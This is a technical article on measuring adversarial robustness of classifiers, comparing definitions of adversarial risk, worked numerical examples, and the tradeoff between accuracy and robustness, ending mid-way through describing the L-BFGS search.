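# Measuring adversarial robustness in neural networks: attacks and formal risk

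## Adversarial examples and the risk to be measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an adversary alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then puts the photograph in an unrelated category. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such changes. Researchers usually measure it by attacking the model and counting the errors they cause, but the quantity they want to measure is a probability that is defined without reference to any attack.

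Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such changes for every image they tried, in every network they studied, and called the results adversarial examples. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, had already analysed spam filtering as a game against a sender who rewrites messages with as little effort as possible to get them past the filter. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field from that work and complain that many later papers date it a decade too late.

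### Classifiers, loss and risk

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, which is a row of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. For a small grey image of a handwritten digit, x has one number per pixel, from 0 for blank paper to 1 for full ink, and the possible labels are the ten digits. Each input has a correct label y. A loss function scores a single answer. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 if f(x) = y and 1 if not. It is usually written 1{f(x) ≠ y}, where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false.

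How often a classifier errs depends on the inputs it receives. Statistical learning theory assumes that pairs (x, y) are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution. The expected risk, or risk, is the average loss over that distribution. *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* notes that with 0-1 loss, the risk is the probability of an error. Since the distribution is unknown, people instead compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over a finite sample. Vapnik gives the example of a five-layer network that read digits from US mail with an error of 5.1% on 2,007 test examples, or about 102 mistakes. The test examples must be separate from the training data, because training lowers the network's error on the examples it trains on. A classifier's clean error is the share of inputs it gets wrong when nobody has tampered with them.

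Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a model with low expected risk may still do arbitrarily badly on some particular input, which matters wherever a single catastrophic failure is unacceptable. Worst-case risk, the highest loss on any input that can occur, accounts for such failures. But under 0-1 loss it equals 1 for any classifier that gets even one possible input wrong, so it can't distinguish a classifier that fails on half of all inputs from one that fails on one in a billion. It is also infeasible to compute, because that would require searching the whole input space and already knowing the right label everywhere. Adversarial risk is a compromise that averages over randomly drawn inputs, as expected risk does, but uses the highest loss among each input's neighbours.

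### How far an input may move

Defining "neighbours" requires a measure of distance, and the literature mostly uses two. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single number changes. The L2 norm is the change's ordinary length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes.

Which of two changes is larger can depend on whether we use the L-infinity or L2 norm. In a 28 by 28 pixel image of a digit, darkening all 784 pixels by 0.1 has an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Changing one pixel from blank (0) to full ink (1) has a norm of 1 under both. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 therefore allows only the first change, while an L2 limit of 1 allows only the second.

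The perturbation set of an input x contains every version of x that the adversary may use, including x itself. Often it is a ball containing everything within a distance ε (epsilon) of x in some norm. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) want the set to capture which images look alike to a person, but they use the L-infinity ball and leave richer notions of similarity to future work.

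A very small ε can be justified without relying on human perception. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observe that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the range. If every pixel changes by less than that, the stored image could not have recorded the change, and a classifier has no good reason to alter its answer. Experiments often use much larger values of ε, which need a different justification. Uesato and colleagues ask for an ε small enough that the true label stays the same throughout the set. Because of this condition, an evaluator can reuse y as the right answer for every changed version without asking anyone to label them again.

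Biggio and Roli list four things an adversary may know: the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm with its objective, and the trained parameters. An attacker who knows all four has perfect knowledge, and such an attack is usually called white-box. Few real attackers know this much. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that spammers did, but conceded that the assumption was unlikely to hold in practice. It is still the sensible assumption for a worst-case measurement, because a white-box attacker can do anything that a less informed one can.

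### The definition

Write B(x, ε) for the ball of radius ε around x. The adversarial risk of a classifier f is then

R(ε) = E[ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

where E stands for the average over random pairs (x, y). The formula is easiest to read from the inside. Draw an input with its label. Check the classifier's answer on every x′ in the ball. If even one answer differs from y, the maximum is 1; if none does, it is 0. Averaging these zeros and ones over all draws gives the probability that a random input has at least one error within reach.

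With ε = 0 the ball contains only x, so R(0) is the clean error. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so R(ε) never decreases as ε grows. An input with one misclassified neighbour counts as much as an input with millions of them, however hard that one is to find. The formula does not include the attacker's knowledge or skill, which matter only when someone tries to compute R(ε).

Mądry and colleagues state the definition for any loss function and use it to train networks as well as to test them. In training, they look for the parameters that minimize the expected worst-case loss. They trace problems of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

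### Why the maximum is hard to compute

A random sample of inputs is enough to estimate the outer average. The maximum is harder because there are too many perturbations to check one by one. Even if the adversary could only move each of 784 pixels up or down by exactly ε, there would be 2^784 candidates, roughly 1 followed by 236 zeros, and the ball contains infinitely many more.

Some classifiers have enough structure to make the search unnecessary. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proved that if a network computes only linear functions, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether its answer stays constant on an L-infinity ball. Activation functions make deep networks nonlinear. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Fixing which ReLUs are on and which are off makes the network linear, so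 linear programming can find an error or rule one out for that pattern. But n ReLUs have up to 2^n on-off patterns, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that a solver that checks them one by one has to solve that many linear problems in the worst case. The paper tested 45 networks that are tiny by current standards, but each has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2^300 patterns, which is about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

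A cleverer method can skip most of the patterns, and the same paper reports proofs of various properties of those networks. But no known method is fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. A method that always solved it in polynomial time would also give polynomial-time solutions to a huge class of problems that have resisted decades of effort. An L-infinity ball is a box, so the question is whether any point in a box leads to a wrong output. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that questions of this kind are NP-complete even for ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer.

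A linear score doesn't always make the problem easy either. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, a spammer faces a filter that adds up evidence from separate features. Each feature takes a different amount of effort to change, and the changes are all-or-nothing. Finding the successful combination that takes the least effort is also NP-hard, because it contains the knapsack problem of packing the most value into a limited weight. However, a standard algorithm can get as close to the best answer as one likes.

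For large networks, most researchers resort to gradient ascent. The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient gives no direction to follow. They instead maximize a surrogate loss, a smooth function that rises as the network gets closer to an error. This function has many separate local maxima. Mądry and colleagues ran gradient ascent from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima they found were far apart but had nearly the same loss, which gives some hope that a few runs are enough. They acknowledged that the experiment could not rule out an isolated maximum with a much higher loss. If the network's answer at such a maximum is wrong, that one point is enough for the image to count as an error in R(ε).

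### An example with 100 features

The whole calculation is short in a simple linear case. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given y, the input has 100 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0.2y and standard deviation 1. The classifier outputs the sign of the sum of the features.

One feature alone is only slightly better than chance, since its sign disagrees with the label 42% of the time. The sum is much more accurate. The score s is the sum multiplied by y, so the classifier is right exactly when s is positive. The mean of s is 100 × 0.2 = 20. The variances add up to 100, so the standard deviation is 10. The classifier errs when s falls at least two standard deviations below its mean. Since s is normal, the clean error is 2.3%.

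Now let an adversary move every feature by up to ε. The best move is obvious. Push all 100 features against the label by the full ε, and the score drops by 100ε. No allowed change can lower it further, since each feature contributes at most ε to the drop. An input therefore has an error in its ball when s is below 100ε, and with Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t,

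R(ε) = Φ((100ε − 20) / 10) = Φ(10ε − 2).

| L-infinity limit ε | Mean score after the worst change | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 15.9% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | −10 | 84.1% |

Changing each feature by 0.2, a fifth of its standard deviation, reduces the classifier's accuracy from almost 98% to 50%. Across 100 features, this change has an L2 norm of 0.2 × √100 = 2. No other change with that norm reduces accuracy more, so accuracy also falls to 50% under an L2 limit of 2. Worst-case risk can't distinguish between classifiers here. Normal distributions have positive density everywhere, so any input can occur with either label, and every classifier has a worst-case risk of 1.

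Small changes raise the error so much because there are many features. If there were only 4, with means of +1 or −1 and the same standard deviation, the clean error would again be 2.3%, but changes of 0.2 would raise it only to 5.5%. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in a linear model with n weights of average size m, the worst change of at most ε per feature moves the score by εmn, which grows with n. In their example, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error of 1.6% on the original images and 99% after the worst changes of size 0.25.

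Averaging the error over random changes can greatly underestimate the maximum, because the movements mostly cancel. Suppose that, in the example, a coin toss decides whether each feature moves up or down by 0.2. Every such change is as large, in the L-infinity norm, as the one that produced the 50% error. But the effect on the score has mean zero and a standard deviation of only 0.2 × √100 = 2, so the standard deviation of s rises from 10 to √104, about 10.2, and the error from 2.3% to 2.5%. An input with the average score of 20 reaches the boundary only if all 100 coins fall against it, a chance of one in 2^100, so repeating the experiment a million times would not help.

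Trained networks behave similarly. A small digit-reading network tested by Szegedy and colleagues got every image wrong after tailored changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, but none wrong after random noise of size 0.1. Training on random noise also helps little. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on images with random noise on each pixel, and it still failed on 86.2% of images changed by a one-step attack, compared with 89.4% for a network without such training. Training on attacked images lowered the failure rate to 17.9%. The average error over random changes is a good measure of how a classifier handles a noisy sensor, but it can be close to zero while R(ε) is close to one.

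The 84.1% error rate in the last row of the table is far worse than guessing because the adversary knows the label and shifts the features against it. With ε = 0.3, the features of a positive input average −0.1 instead of +0.2, so most of these inputs look more like negatives than positives. Someone who saw only the changed features and didn't know about the adversary would give the same answer as the classifier. The formula still counts that answer as an error because it compares f(x′) with the label of the original x.

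## Deciding what counts as an error

R(ε) compares f(x′), the classifier's answer on a changed input x′, with the label of the original input x. Some researchers compare f(x′) with a different label, which can give a very different risk for the same classifier and ε.

### Three definitions

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by this comparison. Let c be the true rule, which gives the correct label of every possible input, including those that only an adversary would produce. An input x counts as an error if some x′ in the ball B(x, ε) meets the condition in the table.

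| Definition | Condition | What f(x′) ought to match |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | The classifier's answer on the original input |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | The true label of the original input |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The true label of the changed input |

The risk is the probability that a random x counts as an error. Under the error-region definition, this is Pr[∃ x′ ∈ B(x, ε): f(x′) ≠ c(x′)]. The formulas for the other two definitions differ only in the last term, c(x′).

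The prediction-change definition needs no labels. Diochnos and colleagues attribute it to Szegedy and colleagues, among others. The corrupted-instance definition is named for the idea that the classifier receives a damaged copy of x and has to recover the label of the original. R(ε) and the training objective of Mądry and colleagues are both risks of this kind. In the error-region definition, the adversary tries to push x into the error region, which is the set of inputs on which f and c disagree. Diochnos and colleagues prefer this definition because a successful attack then always ends at an input that the classifier gets wrong. Pydi and Jog (2022) point out in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that theorists also call corrupted-instance risk "constant-in-the-ball" and error-region risk "exact-in-the-ball".

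The definitions agree if the classifier labels every original input correctly, so that f(x) = c(x), and if small changes to an input don't change its true label, so that c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in the ball. Then f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are all the same label, and comparing f(x′) with any of them gives the same result.

If small changes preserve the truth but the classifier gets some original inputs wrong, the corrupted-instance and error-region risks are still equal. The prediction-change risk can be lower because it doesn't count inputs that the classifier gets wrong in the same way throughout the ball. If the classifier gets every original input right but small changes can alter the truth, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks are equal, and the error-region risk may be higher or lower than both.

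A classifier that gives every input the same label has zero prediction-change risk, because its prediction never changes. Yet its accuracy can be as low as one divided by the number of classes, or 10% for digits, as *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes. Corrupted-instance risk penalizes such a classifier, but its disadvantage relative to other classifiers shrinks as the ball grows. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers a ball that covers the whole input space, in which case a constant classifier has the lowest corrupted-instance risk, while the true rule has the lowest error-region risk.

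### The 100-feature example under each definition

With ε = 0.1, the adversary can move the sum of the 100 features by 10 in either direction. If we count errors against the sampled label y, the risk is 15.9%, as in the earlier table.

For prediction change, an input counts if the sum is within 10 of zero, because the adversary can then push it across. This happens when the score s (the sum multiplied by the label) is between −10 and 10, which has probability 15.7%. The missing 0.1% are inputs with s below −10, which the classifier gets wrong by too wide a margin for the adversary to change its prediction. The same relation holds for any classifier. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) splits the corrupted-instance loss into two parts, so that an input counts if the classifier already gets it wrong or if it lies close enough to a point where the prediction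 changes.

The error-region risk requires a true rule, but this example has no obvious one. The same features can occur with either label, so no function of the features always matches the sampled label. The natural substitute is the Bayes-optimal rule, which picks the more probable label for each input and therefore has the lowest possible clean error. Here the more probable label is the sign of the sum, so the Bayes-optimal rule is the classifier itself. An adversary who pushes the sum across zero changes both the classifier's answer and the more probable label, so the error-region risk is 0% for every ε.

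| Classifier | Clean error | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the sum | 2.3% | 15.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Always +1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 57.9% |

The second classifier ignores its input, so it does better than the first by prediction change, but it does worse by the other measures. Its error-region risk exceeds its clean error because the adversary can also move inputs with a small positive sum to points where −1 is the more probable label, and the classifier still outputs +1.

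The zero in the first row is a little strange. Every ball contains the original input, so one would expect the adversarial risk to be at least as high as the clean error of 2.3%. In NIPS's published reviews, a reviewer of *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos et al., 2018) called such behaviour counter-intuitive. It occurs because the clean error is measured against the sampled labels, while the error-region risk is measured against the Bayes-optimal rule. If we used the rule for both, the clean error would also be zero, but neither figure would reflect the classifier's disagreement with 2.3% of the sampled labels.

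### When the classifier fails to react

The error-region risk is the most lenient measure in the first row of that table, but it can also be the strictest, as Diochnos and colleagues show with monotone conjunctions. A monotone conjunction is a rule that outputs yes if every bit on a certain list is 1, and no otherwise. For example, the list might be bits 1, 5 and 8. The inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits, and the distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ.

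They calculated robustness for these rules, defined as the average number of bits an adversary has to flip to cause an error. Let |f| be the length of the classifier's list and |c| the length of the true rule's list.

- **Prediction change:** the robustness is exactly |f|/2 + 2^−|f|.
- **Corrupted instance:** it is between |f|/4 and |f| + 1/2.
- **Error region:** it is infinite if f = c, and otherwise between min(|f|, |c|)/16 and min(|f|, |c|) + 1.

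The first formula is easy to check. On average, half of the bits on the classifier's list are 0, and the adversary has to flip all of them to turn a no into a yes. With probability 2^−|f|, all the bits on the list are already 1, and one flip turns the yes into a no.

The error-region result depends on the shorter of the two lists. A typical input fails both, so to make f and c disagree, the adversary only has to satisfy the shorter list while leaving some bit on the other list at 0. Making the classifier's list longer than the true one therefore raises its robustness under the first two definitions but has little effect under the third.

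They then tested classifiers that the FIND-S algorithm had learned from examples, with n = 100. FIND-S starts with all 100 bits on its list and removes every bit that is 0 in any training example whose correct answer is yes. The researchers tried 30 lengths for the true list, from 1 to 100, and ran the algorithm 500 times for each. Every run used a new true rule, a new training sample of 7,232 examples, and 10,000 fresh inputs to estimate the robustness.

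When the true list had at most 8 bits, FIND-S always recovered it exactly. When it had between 20 and 99 bits, FIND-S learned almost nothing. A random string satisfies a 20-bit list about once in a million, so the training sample almost never contained a string labeled yes, and FIND-S kept all 100 bits on its list. The resulting classifier labels every string no except the one made entirely of ones. Its clean error is still tiny, because no is nearly always the correct label.

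This classifier has a robustness of about 50 bits under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Its error-region robustness is about half the length of the true list, or 10 bits for a list of 20. A classifier that has recovered an 8-bit rule perfectly has infinite error-region robustness, but its prediction-change robustness is just over 4 bits. Under the prediction-change definition, the classifier that learned nothing is therefore about twelve times as robust as the perfect one.

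The errors that only the error-region definition counts are those where the true answer changes but the classifier's output doesn't. After about 10 flips, the true answer has changed from "no" to "yes", and the classifier still outputs "no". The prediction-change definition doesn't count this as an error because the prediction hasn't changed. The corrupted-instance definition doesn't either, because "no" was the right answer for the original string.

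The gap between the measures depends on the learning algorithm. The same researchers tested a second algorithm, which keeps its list to at most 8 bits in this setting. For true lists of 20 bits or more, all three measures nearly coincided because the classifier's list was always shorter. The inputs were also uniformly random bit strings, which are not much like photographs, so the experiment proves that the definitions can disagree but gives little evidence of how often they do.

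Low error-region risk is hard to achieve even for rules this simple. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) proves that no efficient algorithm can learn monotone conjunctions robustly in this sense from uniformly random strings if the number of bits the adversary may flip grows faster than the logarithm of n. When the true list is that long, a sample of reasonable size is likely to contain no string labeled yes, so it gives no information about which bits are on the list.

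### A definition with an extra condition

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a narrower definition. They start from a base classifier g, whose judgement sets the standard. In vision tasks, g is a person. Moving x to x′ is adversarial only if three things are true: f agrees with g on x, g gives x and x′ the same label, and f gives x′ a different one. Their adversarial risk is

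E[ max over x′ in B(x, ε) with g(x′) = g(x) of ( 1{f(x′) ≠ g(x)} − 1{f(x) ≠ g(x)} ) ].

The restriction on x′ excludes changes that alter the right answer, and the subtraction removes mistakes that the classifier makes without an adversary. If f is already wrong on x, the second term is 1 and the difference can't exceed 0. If f is right on x, the difference is 1 whenever an allowed change makes f wrong. The formula therefore gives the probability that the classifier is right on the original input and that an adversary can make it wrong without changing the right answer. Ordinary mistakes count toward the standard risk, which is reported and minimized as a separate term.

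Anyone who uses this definition has to look at both adversarial risk and standard risk. In the 100-feature example, with the Bayes-optimal rule as g, the adversarial risk is 0% for both the sign of the sum and the classifier that always answers +1. All of the second classifier's errors are counted in its standard risk.

Adversarial risk in Suggala and colleagues' sense leaves out cases where the true answer changes and the classifier fails to react. The FIND-S classifier that kept all 100 bits when the true list had 20 says yes to only one string, and the true rule also says yes to that string, so an adversary can never get a wrong yes from it. A wrong no counts only if the classifier said yes to the original, which happens for one string in 2^100. Its adversarial risk is therefore practically zero, and so is its standard risk. Yet an adversary who may flip about ten bits can usually reach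 a string on which the classifier is wrong. Whether that should count depends on the application. A spam filter that ignores the words that turn a harmless message into a fraudulent one has a serious fault, which neither risk would reflect.

### Do small changes alter the true label?

The same NIPS reviewer raised the more basic objection that the error-region definition differs from the earlier ones only when a small change can alter the correct class. Research on adversarial examples usually deals with changes too small to do that, and the reviewer argued that the definitions coincide in this case.

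This reasoning is nearly right. For prediction change to agree with the other two definitions, the classifier must also start out correct, but those two agree whenever the truth is constant across the ball. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, bounded the difference between those two for classifiers that output a probability for each label, with error measured as a distance between the classifier's probabilities and the true ones. Let C be the average, over inputs x, of the largest distance between the true probabilities at x and those at any x′ in the ball. Then the errors measured against the truth at x and at x′ differ by at most C. This follows from the triangle inequality, since the distance from f(x′) to one truth is at most its distance to the other plus the distance between the two.

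The argument also works for plain labels, where C is the probability that the true label changes somewhere in the ball. In the 100-feature example, C is 15.7% and accounts for the whole gap between the two risks when we use the Bayes-optimal rule as the truth for both. If C is zero, the two risks are equal.

So whether the objection holds depends on the size of C at the limits people use. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They took test images and moved each towards a similar-looking image of a different digit, without changing any pixel by more than ε. They then asked a group of people to label the results, and counted a change as a success if at least 70% of the group agreed on a new label.

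| L-infinity limit ε | Automated changes that altered the human label | Changes made by hand that altered it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People never relabelled the unchanged images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) also used a limit of 0.3 for their MNIST networks in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Tramèr and colleagues found these changes by a rough search, so the true share of images that a person would relabel after some change within the limit may be higher.

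They also examined a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test images, no change within 0.4 can alter its correct answer. Its corrupted-instance risk at that limit is therefore at most 13%. But the network agreed with the human labels on only 60% of the automatically changed images and 12% of those changed by hand. If the human label is the truth, its error-region risk on the handmade set is about 88%. These are the same failures to react as in the bit-string experiment, but in a neural network on a standard benchmark. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks that were more robust to ordinary attacks did worse on such images.

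For photographs the limits are smaller and the effect is weaker. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 74% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They showed people the attacked images that had fooled the network and estimated that the original label no longer fitted about 10% of all attacked images, which would account for perhaps 10 of the 26 percentage points of error under attack. The human study was small, so the 10% is rough.

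The reviewer's premise was probably safer in 2018 than it became later. Tsipras and colleagues compared attacks on ordinary networks with attacks on networks trained to resist them, allowing much larger changes to the images than were allowed in training. The attacked images looked like noisy versions of the originals for the ordinary networks, but often looked like real members of another class for the resistant ones. An attacker who has to change the features a network uses to recognize a horse may produce an image that no longer shows a horse.

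The objection is sound for changes below 1/255, which an 8-bit image can't store. Corrupted-instance risk is then the practical choice because it uses the original labels, which the evaluator already has. The objection fails for changes of 0.3 or 0.4 on MNIST. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the choice of definition may change the result by about ten points, compared with the three-point gain that Bartoldson and colleagues reported over the previous best network.

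A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one under which same-label inputs are always closer than different-label ones is as hard as the classification task. With such a distance, one could classify any input by its nearest labelled neighbour. Chowdhury and Urner suggest varying the radius instead. In the version that one can compute from data, each example gets a ball whose radius is a fixed fraction of the distance to the nearest example with a different label. If the fraction is at most one half, balls with different labels never overlap, so the classifier never has to give one point two labels. But a person might not give every point in a ball the same label.

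### Does robustness conflict with accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues argue that a classifier may have to give up accuracy to become robust, even with unlimited training data. Their proof uses a model much like the 100-feature example, with one extra feature. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. The other d features are normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

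Suppose d = 100 and η = 0.3. The sum of the 100 weak features then predicts the label with 99.9% accuracy, much better than the first feature alone. But an adversary who may move every feature by 2η = 0.6 can shift the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so that the weak features have the same distribution as those of an input with the opposite label. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.6 can't reverse its sign.

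They prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against this adversary. With p = 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. The argument rests on the 5% of clean inputs whose first feature disagrees with the label, and so usually with the weak features too. A classifier with a total error of 1% can be wrong on at most a fifth of these inputs, so it must follow the weak features on the rest. The attack makes 95% of all inputs look like these, but with the label reversed. The classifier gets them right only where it would have been wrong on the clean data, which is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. The remaining 5% of inputs don't raise this bound. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

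In the theorem, an answer on x′ is an error if it differs from the original label, so the theorem is about corrupted-instance risk. Under the other definitions, the conflict remains only in some cases.

The tradeoff between accuracy and robustness remains when an error is defined as a change in prediction. If a classifier is wrong on at most 1% of clean inputs and at least 81% of attacked ones, the attack must change its answer on at least 80% of inputs. A classifier that uses only the first feature never changes its answer, but it loses about five percentage points of accuracy.

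Under the error-region definition, with the Bayes-optimal rule as the truth, accuracy and robustness do not conflict. The most accurate classifier possible is the true rule, so its error-region risk is zero. Its answer changes when the adversary shifts the weak features, but so does the more probable label. Suggala and colleagues' definition gives the same result. They prove more generally that if the base classifier g is Bayes-optimal, any classifier that minimizes the standard risk plus any non-negative multiple of their adversarial risk is also Bayes-optimal. This is because g has the lowest possible standard risk and no adversarial risk, so no other classifier can lower the total by giving up accuracy.

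This result depends on who decides the true label. Suppose people decide it and notice only the first feature, not the weak ones. Then the true label never changes under the attack, and a 99% accurate classifier has an error-region risk of at least 80%. The conflict returns, now between the labels in the data and people's judgement. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off returns when g is not Bayes-optimal. Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than some networks on certain benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. On such benchmarks, a human g would not be Bayes-optimal.

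Even under the corrupted-instance definition, the conflict arises only when classes lie close together. Suggala and colleagues prove that it disappears if some Bayes-optimal rule predicts the same label throughout the ball of radius ε around almost every input. They illustrate this with points from two squares of side 2, set 2 apart. The label is +1 for 70% of points in the right-hand square and 30% in the left-hand square, so no classifier can have a clean error below 30%. They trained linear classifiers on 100,000 such points to minimize clean and corrupted-instance risk together. The clean error stayed at 30% as long as ε was at most 1, half the width of the gap. For larger ε, it could rise if the objective gave enough weight to the adversarial risk.

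Chowdhury and Urner construct distributions with well-separated classes in which a perturbation radius only slightly larger than the gap between them makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust one label half of all inputs differently.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, report that images with different labels are well separated in the standard datasets, and they prove that a classifier can then be both accurate and robust. This is compatible with the studies in which people relabelled slightly changed images, because the two findings concern different inputs. Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in the datasets. The relabelled images lay between those images, where the dataset has no examples and a classifier can give any answer without losing clean accuracy. For example, the predictions of the network with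 the guarantee on MNIST stayed the same there, which gave it a low corrupted-instance risk and a high error-region risk. Closer pairs with different labels may also exist among images that nobody has collected.

If the classes are separated, the loss of accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues observed in robustly trained networks needs another explanation. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the training methods, which either allow the network's output to change too quickly near the data or generalize poorly to new images. A shortage of data may also contribute. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) proves that ordinary and robust training lead to the same classifier in the limit of infinite data, if the Bayes-optimal prediction is constant on every perturbation set. Any loss of accuracy in that setting therefore comes from having too few examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust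 Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes more data. However, a shortage of data alone doesn't explain why Tsipras and colleagues found that robust training helped clean accuracy when there were few examples, especially on MNIST, and hurt it as the number grew.

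Pang and colleagues blame the definition itself. In a one-dimensional example with known true probabilities, they trained a network to minimize its error against the truth at x. At first, its error against the truth at x′ fell too. Once the first error dropped below C (about 0.12), the network had become smoother than the truth and the second error began to rise.

But an accurate classifier isn't necessarily robust, even under a definition that removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suggala and colleagues construct a linear classifier whose clean error is within two percentage points of the best possible, while its adversarial risk is at least 95%, even by their own narrow definition. The classifier puts a tiny weight on each of a great many irrelevant features, and an adversary can change all of them at once without affecting the true label.

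## Choosing between distance and error rate

Whichever definition of an error one adopts, adversarial risk depends on the limit ε, and nothing in the definition fixes its value. Early work on neural networks often avoided the choice. Instead of setting a limit and counting the inputs with an error inside it, researchers asked how far each input had to move before the network got it wrong. The minimum distance of an input x with label y is

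d(x) = min of ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ y

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change in the chosen norm. An input that the classifier already gets wrong has a minimum distance of 0.

### Adversarial risk as a distribution of distances

An input has an error within ε exactly when its minimum distance is at most ε. Adversarial risk is therefore

R(ε) = Pr[d(x) ≤ ε],

which statisticians call the distribution function of d. A graph of R against ε starts at the clean error and reaches 50% at the median distance.

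The average distance appears on the same graph as an area:

average d = ∫₀^∞ (1 − R(ε)) dε.

An input with a minimum distance of 0.3 is safe at every ε below 0.3 and unsafe from there on. Plotting 1 where it is safe and 0 where it is unsafe gives a block of height 1 and width 0.3, whose area equals the minimum distance. Averaging these graphs over all inputs gives the curve 1 − R(ε), so the area under that curve is the average minimum distance. On the graph of R, this is the area between the curve and the 100% line.

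Diochnos and colleagues prove the same identity for strings of bits, where distances are whole numbers and the area becomes the sum of 1 − R(r) over r = 0, 1, 2, …. Suppose a classifier outputs yes only if two particular bits are both 1, and a change of prediction counts as an error. The adversary needs two flips if both bits are 0 and one flip otherwise, so the average over the four equally likely cases is 1.25. The risk is 0% at r = 0, 75% at r = 1 and 100% at r = 2, so the sum is also 1 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.25.

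Very different curves can have the same area above them. Suppose every input of one model has a minimum distance of 0.2, while another model has half its inputs at 0.05 and half at 0.35. Both models average 0.2. The 100-feature classifier from the earlier example has almost the same average, 0.201.

| Model | Average distance | R(0.1) | R(0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0% | 100% |
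| Half at 0.05, half at 0.35 | 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| Sign of the sum of 100 features | 0.201 | 15.9% | 84.1% |

The uniform model makes no errors at ε = 0.1 but fails on every input at ε = 0.3, while the split model fails on half its inputs at both. Their averages are equal, and an evaluator who is free to choose ε can make either model look better. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, use a similar pair and prove a general result. For any two lists of ε values that do not overlap, they construct a data distribution and two classifiers, one with lower risk at every value on the first list and the other with lower risk at every value on the second.

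If the application sets a limit, the error rate at that limit is the better measure. The average also rises with increases in distance far beyond any limit that matters. Moving the split model's safer inputs from 0.35 to 0.75 would double its average to 0.4 without changing the risk at any ε below 0.35. In an extreme case, a digit classifier that always answers "7" has an infinite average despite its poor accuracy, because no change to a picture of a 7 can make it err and the minimum distance for those inputs is therefore infinite.

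But often nobody knows the right limit, and then the average at least doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice.

### The L-BFGS search

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest change r, in the L2 norm, that makes a network give an image x some chosen wrong label l, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1. The requirement that f(x + r) equal l is awkward to impose directly, so they replaced it with a penalty and minimized

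c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l).

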